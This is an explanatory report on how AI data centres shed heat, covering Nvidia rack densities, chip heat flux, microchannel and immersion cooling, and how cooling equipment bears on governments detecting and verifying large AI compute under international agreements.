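# Cooling limits on AI data centres and what they mean for monitoring compute

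## How a data centre sheds heat, and why monitors care

A data centre is a building, or group of buildings, that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Those built for artificial intelligence (AI) hold thousands of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). The chips sit in servers, which are stacked in tall cabinets called racks. The chips are used for training, in which a model learns from data, and inference, in which people use the finished model. Both take a lot of electricity. Han, Li and colleagues note in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) that a single AI campus can draw hundreds of megawatts, which is enough for a mid-sized city.

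Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. A chip does no mechanical work, and the signals that leave it carry almost no energy, so a processor that draws a kilowatt gives off a kilowatt of heat, like a small electric heater. For as long as the machines run, that heat has to leave the chip, the rack, the building and finally the site. How operators manage this affects where they can put AI computers and how many fit in one place. Cooling also matters to people who want governments to be able to find and measure AI computing, because much of the machinery that removes the heat stands outdoors.

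### From the transistor to the outside air

Heat starts in a chip's transistors, microscopic switches where current meets resistance and warms the silicon. In an air-cooled server, the heat passes through the chip's casing into a finned metal heat sink, and fans blow room air across the fins. In direct-to-chip cooling, it passes instead into a cold plate, a metal plate with liquid running through it. Immersion cooling uses neither and submerges the whole server in a liquid that does not conduct electricity.

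Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, traces the heat through three loops. The IT cooling loop carries it out of the rack in air or liquid. A heat exchanger passes it to the primary loop, which usually contains water and often runs through a refrigeration machine. The outdoor loop then carries it to equipment on the roof or in the yard that releases it to the atmosphere, a step called heat rejection. Sites can also send heat to rivers, the sea or nearby buildings that need warmth, but most use the air. Some newer designs omit the primary loop and connect the racks' liquid circuit to an outdoor radiator through a single heat exchanger.

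Liquid cooling rarely removes all the heat from a rack. Han and colleagues estimate that about 20% or more still leaves by air, even when liquid cools the main chips. An AI hall therefore often needs both liquid and air cooling systems, and the air system needs the colder supply.

### How much coolant a kilowatt needs

The same equation holds for every loop:

Q = ṁ × c × ΔT

Q is the heat carried away, in watts. The flow ṁ is the mass of coolant that passes each second, c is its specific heat capacity (the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree), and ΔT is how much the coolant warms on its way through.

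Suppose a server gives off 1 kW and the coolant may warm by 10 °C. Water has a specific heat capacity of about 4,180 joules per kilogram per degree, so the flow must be 1,000 ÷ (4,180 × 10), or 0.024 kilograms a second. That is about 1.4 litres a minute, a slow trickle from a tap. Air has a specific heat capacity of about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree, so the server needs 0.1 kilograms a second. At 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, that is about 5,000 litres of air a minute. Most of the difference comes from density. Water is over 800 times denser than air, according to the glossary of the data centre operator Stream Data Centers, and each kilogram absorbs about four times as much heat. In practice, engineers allow slightly more liquid than this calculation gives. The trade magazine Intelligent Data Centres gives 1.5 litres a minute per kilowatt as a common design figure for water mixed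 with antifreeze.

Either air or water can cool a single server, but air cooling gets harder as racks fill up. At 130 kW, a level that AI racks have now reached, water cooling takes a little under 190 litres a minute, which fits through a pipe about 4 centimetres wide. Air cooling would take roughly 650 cubic metres a minute, equivalent to a 30-kilometre-an-hour wind through the entire front of the cabinet. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of fan speed, so doubling the airflow takes about eight times the power. In dense air-cooled servers, the fans can use 10% to 20% of the server's electricity, according to CIBSE Journal's *Module 254*, a training article for building engineers.

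Liquid cooling solves this problem only indoors. If the heat ends up in the air, the same equation applies outdoors, where the coolant is air regardless of what cooled the racks. Shedding 100 MW with a 10 °C rise in air temperature takes a great many fans in the open, which together must move about 8,300 cubic metres of air every second, more than the volume of three Olympic swimming pools.

### Dry coolers, chillers and cooling towers

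The simplest outdoor machine is the dry cooler, a big radiator with fans. Warm liquid runs through its pipes, outside air blows across them, and no water evaporates.

A cooling tower sprays warm water into a stream of moving air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, and the cooler water that remains falls to the bottom and is recirculated. A litre of water removes nearly sixty times as much heat by evaporating as it does by warming 10 °C. Operators need a steady supply of fresh water to replace both what evaporates and what they regularly drain to limit the build-up of minerals.

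A chiller is an industrial-scale refrigerator. Its compressor uses electricity to pump heat from cool water to a hotter circuit, so it can supply coolant colder than the outside air. The hotter circuit still needs a cooling tower or a bank of fans to shed both the servers' heat and the energy the compressor adds. Operators prefer to leave the chiller off, and they call the hours when they can "free cooling".

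The number of such hours depends on the weather. A dry cooler can only cool its liquid towards the dry-bulb temperature, the reading on an ordinary thermometer. Masanet's rule of thumb is a gap of 5 °C, so if the racks accept coolant at 45 °C, a dry cooler is sufficient in air of up to 40 °C. A cooling tower can do better because its limit is the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that air can reach by evaporating water into it. The drier the air, the further the wet-bulb temperature falls below the dry-bulb temperature. Desert air at 40 °C and 20% relative humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of about 23 °C, which gives a cooling tower an advantage of 17 °C. At 32 °C and 80% humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is about 29 °C, and the advantage shrinks to 3 °C.

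Whether a data centre needs chillers depends as much on the coolant temperature its chips can tolerate as on the climate. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated cold-plate systems with weather data from 57 cities in 19 climate zones. For a site in any zone to do without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year, the coolant had to be at least 33 °C with evaporation, or 49 °C with dry coolers. They averaged the cities within each zone, so an unusually hot site could still need chillers more often. At 45 °C, the limit for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, dry coolers alone would be enough on 77% of the world's land.

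### PUE and WUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE), one of two ratios the industry uses to score cooling, is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy use of its IT equipment. A perfect score is 1. A site whose servers and network gear use 100 MW, and whose cooling, power conversion and lighting use another 20 MW, has a PUE of 1.2. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025, and the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more. Both figures appear in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the notes to the research group's database of AI data centres. Zhang and colleagues calculate that today's liquid cooling could reach a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08 with no chiller running and very efficient power equipment.

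PUE is easy to misread. Fans inside a server count as IT equipment, so an air-cooled site can look more efficient than it is. Warmer coolant has a similar effect because it reduces the energy chillers use, but hotter chips draw more power. Zhang and colleagues found that the coolant temperature with the best PUE is not always the one with the lowest total energy use. PUE also varies with the weather and the workload. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulated a site in Tampa, Florida, to compare a warm-water system that used a dry cooler with a chilled-water system. In the simulation, the warm-water system had the worse PUE in 785 hours of the year, all at the lowest computing load and in cool, dry weather, but never by more than 0.023.

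An outsider who wants to estimate how much computing a site can do needs to know its PUE at peak load on a hot day. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. A site that can draw 140 MW in total would then have about 117 MW for computing at a PUE of 1.2, and 100 MW at 1.4.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. Some operators count all the water they take in, and others count only what they consume, mostly by evaporation, so their figures can't be compared directly. Han and colleagues converted one large operator's reported WUE of 0.13, which counted intake, to about 0.10 for consumption. A dry cooler has a WUE close to zero but usually uses more electricity. Industry disclosures cited by Han and colleagues indicate that evaporative equipment can draw 10% to 35% less power than air-only equipment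 in peak summer conditions, though warm-water racks narrow that gap.

### Why regulators look at chips and data centres

AI models, data and algorithms can be copied by anyone who has the files, but computing power, or compute, requires hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through compute, based on four properties. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they fill industrial buildings and need heavy power and cooling equipment. They are excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Their capacity is quantifiable. Finally, very few companies can make the chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces most of the advanced ones.

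The same work acknowledges that some data centres may not show up in satellite images, and that finding one does not reveal which models it runs or whether its chips are doing AI work at all. Its example of a large cluster, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips drawing more than 25 MW, is small compared with the campuses companies now build.

Regulators turn the idea into law with a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which a rule applies. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government has since revoked it.

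An H100 chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that rate, about 1,600 chips will pass the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and with their servers they will give off about 2 MW of heat. A data centre would have to be far larger than this to be conspicuous.

Progress in algorithms makes this worse for regulators. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a result that takes 90 MW of chips today would take 10 MW in two years. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have to keep falling, and so would the amount of heat to look for. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that the thresholds ignore inference, although extra computing after training can make a model considerably more capable.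 Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first screen and add other controls.

A rule between rival states also needs verification, a way for each side to check that the others comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this into two tasks: confirming that declared computing is what its owner says it is, and establishing that no large undeclared computing exists. Heat matters mainly for the second task, the search for data centres that a party should have reported but did not.

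States can conduct that search with national technical means, the monitoring they do without the other side's consent. Satellites and radar are the classic examples from nuclear arms control. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few US–Soviet nuclear treaties relied on such means alone for verification. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to AI. They describe using visual and thermal images to find cooling units and waste heat, and using energy consumption to estimate the amount of computing. They expect the energy estimates to catch only large violations.

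Opinions differ on how far monitors can rely on this. The commentary to a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), assumes that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept that cooling equipment might distinguish AI sites, but they would rather track chips from the factory onward than rely on finding buildings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as monitoring devices attached to the chips and protection for whistleblowers. Much of this disagreement is about size, because a gigawatt campus is easy to spot but a site with a few megawatts of chips could be mistaken for many other things.

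### Together or apart, visible or not

Cooling can push AI compute both together and apart. Liquid cooling in the racks lets operators pack chips closely, which also shortens the links between them. But every added megawatt needs more outdoor air or water, and a site can run short of either on the hottest days of the year.

A data centre's heat has to leave the site, and cameras can record the size and shape of the equipment that removes it. Whether this is enough to find a data centre and tell how much computing it holds depends heavily on how much compute is in one place.

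## Nvidia's racks and the limits of cooling a chip

Nvidia's AI racks are among the densest machines that data centre operators buy in bulk. If the heat from a single chip or rack limits how much computing can fit in one place, that limit should appear in these racks first.

### From 40 kW to 600 kW

Most data centre racks used to draw less than 10 kW, according to the trade magazine DCD. Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100, brought AI racks to about 40 kW (Roland Berger, *Power, not GPUs, is the limiting factor for AI data centers*, 2026). Such a rack holds four servers, each with eight GPUs and drawing roughly 10 kW. The servers were separate boxes, so an operator with modest cooling could put only two in a rack.

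The next generation, Blackwell, made cooling harder. Its flagship, the GB200 NVL72, is a single rack-sized machine with 72 GPUs that draws 120 to 130 kW. *Vera Rubin*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), describes it as the first rack-sized system above 100 kW to be deployed in large numbers. Many data centres could not cool it, so Nvidia also offered a version that spread the 72 GPUs over two racks.

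The current model is the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia said in August 2026 that it was in full production, and The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* said shipments to eight cloud companies would start that autumn. It still has 72 GPUs but no longer comes in a two-cabinet version. Its power depends partly on the customer, because each Rubin GPU has two default settings, which Chu and colleagues give as 1,800 W and 2,300 W, compared with 1,000 to 1,400 W for Blackwell. The higher setting adds 20% to the rack's power but much less to its speed. The server maker 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell* puts the whole rack at about 190 to 230 kW or more, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kW.

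Some of that heat is there for commercial reasons. Tom's Hardware, citing the bank KeyBanc, reported that Nvidia raised the GPU's rating from 1,800 W to 2,300 W to stay clearly ahead of a rival AMD chip. Chu and colleagues say several large customers run their GPUs below maximum power to get more work from each watt.

The next rack, Kyber, made 600 kW a familiar number in the industry. Nvidia originally planned to ship it in the second half of 2027 (Walton, 2025, *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*). It would have held 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, each with four large pieces of silicon instead of Rubin's two, giving it four times the silicon of a Vera Rubin rack.

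The plan has since changed. Nvidia showed a new design in March 2026, and the supercomputing engineer Lockwood, who examined both versions, thought it had half the GPU density of the earlier one and might now be a 300 kW rack. In July, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) relayed a SemiAnalysis report that Kyber had slipped by more than a year. It also said that Nvidia had replaced the four-piece GPU with a two-piece one. Nvidia replied, "Our roadmap is intact," but would not say whether it meant the original dates. The following week, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the Kyber reports, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (2026).

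Nobody outside Nvidia can say with confidence what a Kyber rack will draw. Halving the original 600 kW figure gives Lockwood's 300 kW. If the new rack amounts to two Vera Rubin racks in one cabinet, 380 to 460 kW is more likely. The 600 kW figure is still useful as a demanding case for cooling, although the 2025 version needed a second cabinet beside it for power and cooling, according to DCD, and so would have averaged 300 kW per rack-sized space.

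### Short wires make dense racks

Nvidia packs its GPUs tightly so that the links between them can be short and fast. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across many. In one common method, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, multiplies that slice by the incoming data and gets a partial answer. The GPUs then have to combine their partial answers before any of them can start on the next layer, and a big model can have a hundred layers or more. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle during each exchange.

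Inside the rack, this traffic runs over NVLink, Nvidia's own type of connection. Nvidia's specifications for Vera Rubin list 3 terabytes a second per GPU over NVLink and 0.45 terabytes a second over the network that leaves the rack. A GPU can therefore exchange data with the other 71 in its rack nearly seven times as fast as with a GPU in the next rack.

NVLink uses copper wires, which weaken a signal with every centimetre it travels. The loss grows with the signal's frequency, so faster links must be shorter. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data centre business, told DCD in 2025 that copper is good for "a meter and a bit" at NVLink's speeds, and that this is "what's driving the density". His colleague Gilad Shainer put the limit at one to two metres and expected it to shrink to nothing when the speed of each wire doubled.

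Optical fibre reaches much further than copper, but it needs lasers and converters at both ends. Nvidia built a prototype called Ranger, which spread its GPUs across a machine the size of a conference stage and joined them with fibre. The optics used half of its power, Buck said, and it never reached production. Passive copper uses almost no power, so Nvidia went back to copper and moved the GPUs closer together.

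SemiAnalysis blames the delay to Nvidia's Kyber rack on the difficulty of manufacturing its circuit board. This rigid board replaces the cables and carries every GPU-to-GPU signal. According to Tom's Hardware, it has 78 layers, covers nearly a square metre and has gaps of 25 micrometres or less between its traces. The same connections would take more than 20,000 separate cables. Power delivery and heat make the board harder to design, but nobody has reported that Nvidia was unable to cool the rack.

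Rack density may stop rising once optical links improve. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia* that the company has announced systems that join GPUs in several racks, using optics built in beside the switch chips. One, the NVL576, links eight racks, though Tom's Hardware expects it to arrive late or in small numbers. Huang told DCD that the benefit of a larger NVLink group probably tails off past 1,000 to 5,000 GPUs. Beyond that, he said, "you don't have to rack it up as densely".

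### Where air cooling gives out

Published figures for the rack power at which air cooling fails vary widely. A Roland Berger article says that the usual way of cooling a room with air breaks down as racks pass 100 kW, while a partner at the firm says in the same article that air can't carry heat away fast enough beyond 200 kW. Elsewhere, the firm warns that equipment designed for racks of 10 to 40 kW can't support the new AI machines.

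Much of the disagreement comes from how far each engineer will let the air warm up. A 40 kW rack whose air may warm by 10 °C needs air moving at about 9 km/h through its entire front, by the flow equation in the previous section. If the air may warm by 20 °C, the same airflow can cool 80 kW. At 200 kW and a 20 °C rise, the air must move at 23 km/h. A 600 kW rack would need about 70 km/h with the same rise, or 140 km/h, which is hurricane force, with a 10 °C rise. None of these numbers is a sharp physical limit, but faster air takes far more fan power, and hotter air leaves less margin for the chips at the back of the server.

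The chip sets another limit. Richard Whitmore, who heads the cooling company Motivair, says in Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* that liquid cooling "became mandatory" once the watts per chip crossed a certain level. He doesn't name the level, which depends on how much room the chip has. Manufacturers sell air-cooled servers with 1,000 W Blackwell GPUs, but eight of those GPUs need a box about 44 centimetres tall, most of it filled by heat sinks and air. According to Nvidia, full liquid cooling lets a system that used to fill six rack slots fit in two.

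Air can cool a kilowatt chip if the chips around it are far enough away, but the copper links require them to be close together. The 40 kW per cabinet sometimes quoted as the limit for air may apply to ordinary server rooms, while the 200 kW figure may be based on the most airflow that anyone could force through a cabinet.

### How concentrated the heat is

Engineers measure how concentrated heat is by heat flux, the power that leaves each square centimetre of a surface. A GPU's average heat flux is its power divided by the total area of its main dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. The machines that print chips can't make a die larger than about 858 square millimetres. The H100 has one die of 814 square millimetres. Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each have two dies near the maximum size, so the calculation below uses 17.2 square centimetres for each GPU.

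| GPU | Power | Area of main dies | Average heat flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 8.1 cm² | 86 W/cm² |
| Blackwell | 1,000–1,400 W | 17.2 cm² | 58–82 W/cm² |
| Rubin | 1,800–2,300 W | 17.2 cm² | 105–134 W/cm² |

An 18-centimetre kitchen hotplate at 1,800 W gives off about 7 watts per square centimetre, so a Rubin GPU at its top setting gives off about 19 times as much heat per unit of area. The figures for Rubin are a little too high, because some of the power goes to memory and to smaller chips beside the main dies.

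Blackwell used up to twice the power of the H100 but was no harder to cool per square centimetre, because Nvidia had also doubled the silicon area. Rubin's main dies are about the same size as Blackwell's, and its top power setting puts 64% more heat through them than Blackwell's did.

The heat has to get from the transistors to the coolant, and every layer on the way resists it. Thermal resistance relates the heat flux to the temperature difference that drives it:

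ΔT = q × R

Here q is the heat flux, and R is the resistance of one square centimetre of the path, in °C·cm²/W. The resistances of successive layers add up. In a Rubin GPU, the heat crosses the silicon, a thin bonding layer, a metal lid, another thin layer and the base of the cold plate, and then enters the liquid.

Even thin layers can add noticeably to a chip's temperature. At 134 watts per square centimetre, three-quarters of a millimetre of silicon adds about 8 °C, and a film of ordinary thermal grease only a twentieth of a millimetre thick would add about 13 °C. This is presumably why Nvidia uses liquid metal, which conducts heat several times better than grease, between the lid and the cold plate. Liquid metal corrodes other metals, and Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia coats the lid in gold to protect it.

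The circuits that multiply matrices also form hot spots, because they give off much more heat per unit area than the rest of the die and that heat has to travel some distance sideways before it evens out. For a round hot spot on a thick piece of silicon, the extra temperature at the centre equals the extra heat flux times the spot's radius, divided by silicon's thermal conductivity. A spot one millimetre across that gives off 300 watts per square centimetre more than its surroundings would be about 12 °C hotter at its centre. The cooling has to keep the hottest spot within its temperature limit, so most of the chip runs cooler than it needs to.

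### How hot the silicon can get

Processors usually slow themselves down somewhere between 85 °C and 105 °C. Hotter transistors leak more current, which makes more heat, and they wear out sooner. Memory is often more sensitive to heat. Dynamic memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that drains away, so the chip has to keep rewriting it. The charge drains faster when the chip is hot. The usual industry rule is to rewrite twice as often above 85 °C and to stay below 95 °C.

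Rubin has eight stacks of this memory beside its main dies. Heat from the lowest layer of each stack must rise through all the layers above it to reach the lid. Chu and colleagues say Nvidia also asked its suppliers to run the memory well above the industry-standard speed. Higher speeds generally mean more heat. The memory could therefore reach its limit before the processor does, even though the processor gives off far more heat.

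The 95 °C limit determines roughly how good the cooling has to be. Nvidia's coolant enters at up to 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C, so near the outlet there is a 40 °C difference to drive heat out of the chip. At 134 watts per square centimetre, the thermal resistance of the entire path can be at most 0.30 °C·cm²/W, or 0.21 if a hot spot takes up 12 °C of that difference. Nvidia says its processors keep their full performance with coolant at 45 °C, so its cold plates must already perform about this well.

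The maximum heat a cold plate can remove depends as much on the coolant temperature as on the plate. Suppose the resistance stays at 0.30 and the operator supplies coolant at 25 °C, which leaves at 35 °C. The available temperature difference is now 60 °C, and the same plate can handle 200 watts per square centimetre, or about 3,400 W for a GPU of Rubin's size. Cold plates can therefore remove roughly 50% more heat than Rubin produces, but operators at most sites would have to run chillers to make the coolant cold enough. Nvidia chose warm coolant to save energy, and it could give up some of that saving if a later chip needed colder coolant.

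### Channels cut into the silicon

Removing the layers would bring a bigger improvement. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease, at Stanford University, cut channels about a twentieth of a millimetre wide into the back of a piece of silicon and pumped water through them. They removed 790 watts per square centimetre with the silicon 71 °C hotter than the incoming water, a resistance of 0.09 °C·cm²/W. With water at 45 °C and a silicon limit of 95 °C, the same channels could remove about 550 watts per square centimetre, four times Rubin's average.

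Later groups have removed more heat. Remco van Erp and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL reported in *Nature* in 2020 that they had designed and built the channels and the electronics together, and removed more than 1,700 watts per square centimetre. Pumping the water took only 0.57 watts per square centimetre, because it entered at many points and so travelled only a short way through the narrow channels, meeting little resistance.

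Another method, two-phase cooling, lets the liquid boil as it passes over the chip. Boiling absorbs a lot of heat without making the liquid any hotter, so the last part of the chip gets coolant as cold as the first. In a test published in 2018, Kevin Drummond and colleagues at Purdue University boiled liquid in channels 15 micrometres wide and removed up to 910 watts per square centimetre. They used a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, which would make a leak much less dangerous. But such liquids absorb relatively little heat when they boil. A kilogram of theirs absorbs about 112 kilojoules, less than three times what a kilogram of water absorbs by warming 10 °C. If the liquid boils too fast, a layer of vapour cuts the surface off from the coolant and the temperature rises sharply.

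These results are for heat flux on small test pieces. The Purdue chip measured 5 millimetres by 5, so even at its record heat flux it gave off only about 230 W, a tenth of what a Rubin GPU does. Microsoft came closer to real conditions in 2025, when it tested channels etched into the back of a GPU. It reported that they removed up to three times as much heat as a cold plate and cut the maximum temperature rise inside the chip by 65%.

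The remaining obstacles are mostly in manufacturing. The channels weaken the silicon and can clog, and every chip needs a seal that holds for years. A cold plate is a separate part that a technician can remove. Nvidia has had little reason to accept the risk while cold plates still cool its chips well enough. If they no longer do, the laboratory results suggest that the channels could cool several more generations of hotter chips.

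### The flow through a rack

Blackwell racks still use fans to cool the parts without cold plates, but liquid removes more than 90% of the heat, Charlie Boyle of Nvidia told DCD. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes Vera Rubin trays with no fans or cables, and Nvidia says that liquid cools every component. Some heat still escapes into the room. Supermicro claims that its liquid system captures over 98% of the heat from a smaller Rubin server. If the same were true of a 227 kW rack, up to about 4.5 kW would escape, which is half the load of an older rack, so the hall still needs some air conditioning.

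Nvidia's coolant is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, a type of antifreeze. The mixture holds slightly less heat than pure water, about 3,950 joules per kilogram per degree. It warms by 10 °C on its way through, so a 130 kW rack needs nearly 200 litres a minute, slightly more than with pure water. A 600 kW rack needs

600,000 ÷ (3,950 × 10) = 15.2 kilograms a second,

or about 900 litres a minute, which would fill a bathtub in ten seconds. A Vera Rubin rack at 227 kW needs about 340 litres a minute.

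An operator can't keep the old pumps, because with only the flow of a 130 kW rack, the coolant in a 600 kW rack would warm by 46 °C and come out at 91 °C, and the last chips on the loop would overheat. The pipe has to grow from about 4 centimetres across to about 9 to keep the liquid at the same speed, since fast liquid wears pipes away. "Even the flow rate around a bend pipe matters", Buck told DCD, because Nvidia's partners have to build plumbing for millions of GPUs.

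Pumping takes little energy. If the coolant loses two bars of pressure around the loop and the pumps are 60% efficient, a 600 kW rack needs about 5 kW of pumping, under 1% of its power. The cooling equipment also costs little compared with the computers. DIGITIMES put the liquid cooling for a Vera Rubin rack at about $55,710, 17% more than for the previous model, while the rack itself sells for millions of dollars.

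### Which buildings can take them

A cluster is a number of racks joined by a network, and an operator who can't put more heat in one rack can buy more racks. Using 100 MW for computing takes 2,500 racks at 40 kW, 440 at 227 kW, or 167 at 600 kW. Even 2,500 racks would fit in a hall about the size of a football pitch, allowing three square metres for each rack and the space around it. The operator can still build the cluster with more racks, but it gets less work out of each chip because more of the traffic has to travel between racks, over slower links.

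The chips' heat does limit where the racks can go. DCD judged that the vast majority of existing data centres could not support a 600 kW rack. A Vera Rubin rack needs liquid piping, a heavy power supply and enough outdoor equipment to reject its heat, so an operator may have to rebuild much of an older hall. Some options require less rebuilding. Supermicro sells a cabinet that stands beside the rack and passes the liquid's heat into the room's air, so a building with no water pipes can take a few racks if its air conditioning is strong enough. Nvidia also supplies Rubin GPUs in servers of eight, which an operator can spread out as thinly as the building requires. Fast NVLink connections then join only eight GPUs, which is a serious handicap for the largest models but much less of one for smaller jobs. Tanks of non-conducting liquid may also make it possible to use buildings that are hard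 to adapt.

Floor space is a poor guide to computing power because the same hall could hold 40 kW racks or 227 kW racks. Power is a better guide, but even when an observer knows which chip a site uses, the number of GPUs can vary widely. Nvidia says that a 100 MW site built to its own reference design can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Supermicro allows 5 MW for every 1,152, or about 23,000 GPUs in 100 MW. Supermicro's plan includes storage and other equipment, and it sizes the cooling for nearly the highest power setting. Nvidia's figure is possible only if the GPUs stay well below that setting, because 40,000 of them at 2,300 W would use 92 MW, leaving 8 MW for everything else on the site. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia expects smoother power use and related measures to allow up to 40% more GPUs under the same power limit.

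Packing chips more tightly shrinks the data hall but not the outdoor space needed for cooling equipment, because 167 densely packed racks give off the same 100 MW of heat as 2,500 less dense ones. The number of racks a site can run depends on its power supply and on how much heat the surrounding air and water can absorb, not on the physics of Nvidia's chips.

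## Immersion cooling and Microsoft's comparison with cold plates

Immersion cooling submerges servers in a tank of non-conducting liquid instead of using cold plates. The liquid touches every component, so the servers need no fans. The densest tanks handle several times the power of any rack Nvidia sells, but few AI operators have bought them. Cold plates have more than 85% of the liquid cooling market, according to the Chinese trade report *曙光液冷“全家桶”亮相WAIC* (陶, 2026).

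### Oil baths and boiling tanks

In single-phase immersion the coolant stays liquid. It is usually mineral oil or a synthetic fluid that boils above 100 °C. A pump moves warm fluid from the tank through a heat exchanger, where water absorbs the heat, and back into the tank. *Enough Hot Air* (2022) also describes tanks without a pump, in which warm fluid rises, cools against a heat exchanger at the side and sinks.

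In two-phase immersion, the coolant boils on the chip. The vapour rises to a water-cooled condenser at the top of the tank, turns back into liquid and falls. Masanet points out that the coolant needs no pump because it circulates entirely inside the tank.

Boiling removes heat far better than slow-moving oil does. For the same rise in temperature, a litre of mineral oil carries about 40% as much heat as a litre of water, and it conducts heat about a fifth as well. Hydrocarbon fluids could once cool processors of only 300 to 350 W, according to the oil industry magazine JPT's *Keppel and Shell Turn to Immersion Cooling To Tackle Data Center Heat*. In 2024 Intel and ExxonMobil presented a new tank design for chips above 800 W, and perhaps above 1 kW, but a Rubin GPU gives off about twice that.

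A two-phase tank keeps the liquid around each chip close to its boiling point. Opteon 2P50, a coolant from the US company Chemours, boils at 48.8 °C, according to a safety review of the fluid by Abele, Smallets and colleagues (2026). When a chip works harder, more bubbles form and the liquid stays at about 49 °C. But in a still pool of such a liquid, an insulating layer of vapour forms on a plain surface when the heat reaches roughly 15 to 20 watts per square centimetre, and a Rubin die gives off up to 134 watts per square centimetre. To cool a 2,300 W GPU this way, engineers would have to spread its heat over 115 to 150 square centimetres of metal, or add a porous coating that lets more liquid reach the surface.

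### Opening the tank

Servers in an immersion tank hang vertically, and lifting one out may take a crane, whereas a technician can slide a server out of an ordinary rack. *Exploring Liquid Cooling for Next-Gen Business Applications* (2023), by the data centre operator Equinix, adds that staff have to keep the fluid stable and prevent spills and evaporation. Oil barely evaporates, but it clings to whatever comes out of the tank.

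Two-phase fluids have the opposite problem: they evaporate easily. At 20 °C the vapour pressure of Opteon 2P50 is nearly a third of normal air pressure, so the air just above an open pool of it could be up to 30% vapour. The recommended limit for workers over an eight-hour shift is 200 parts per million, or 0.02%. Abele and colleagues judge the health hazard to be low. In a four-hour test, rats showed no ill effects at about 1,000 parts per million, although about 8,000 parts per million killed half the rats exposed to it. Chemours supplied nearly all the data. Even if the fluid is as safe as it looks, the tank needs a good seal, and some coolant escapes whenever somebody opens it.

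The coolant is also a large part of the expense, because each tank needs a lot of it. One single-phase tank from the server maker Gigabyte holds 750 litres and can cool up to 80 kW of servers, according to Digitalisation World's *Single-Phase Immersion Cooling*. At that ratio, 100 MW of servers would need about 940,000 litres, more than a third of an Olympic swimming pool. Cold plates need much less coolant, and most of it is water.

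### Microsoft's life-cycle study

A life-cycle assessment adds up what a product consumes and emits from the mining of its raw materials to its disposal. Husam Alissa and colleagues at Microsoft spent more than two years on one that compared air cooling, cold plates, single-phase immersion and two-phase immersion in data centres, and published it in *Nature* in 2025. It covered raw materials, transport, operation, disposal, and the manufacture of chips, servers and cooling equipment. It also included the water used by power stations and component factories, which WUE leaves out.

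Over the whole life cycle, all three liquid methods cut greenhouse gas emissions by 15% to 21%, energy demand by 15% to 20% and water consumption by 31% to 52% compared with air cooling. Cold plates alone cut emissions and energy demand by roughly 15%, and water consumption by 30% to 50%. Moving from cold plates to immersion tanks would therefore cut emissions by at most about 7% and energy demand by at most about 6%. "It was interesting to see that cold plates could be as good", said Teresa Nick, a co-author. Switching from a typical grid to fully renewable power cut emissions far more, by 85% to 90% with any of the four cooling methods.

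The team studied general-purpose processors (CPUs), not AI chips. It expects similar improvements for AI chips and is working on a follow-up. The comparison with air means little for the densest AI racks, which air can't cool. The comparison between cold plates and tanks is still useful, but it is less certain because the gap is only a few percentage points. Some suppliers would not share their manufacturing data, so the team estimated it, and Microsoft warns that the results depend on design assumptions. The company was not using immersion in its own operations, so it had no working fleet of tanks to measure. Alissa said the aim was to give the industry a method and a tool, which Microsoft has made public, rather than to choose the best cooling technology.

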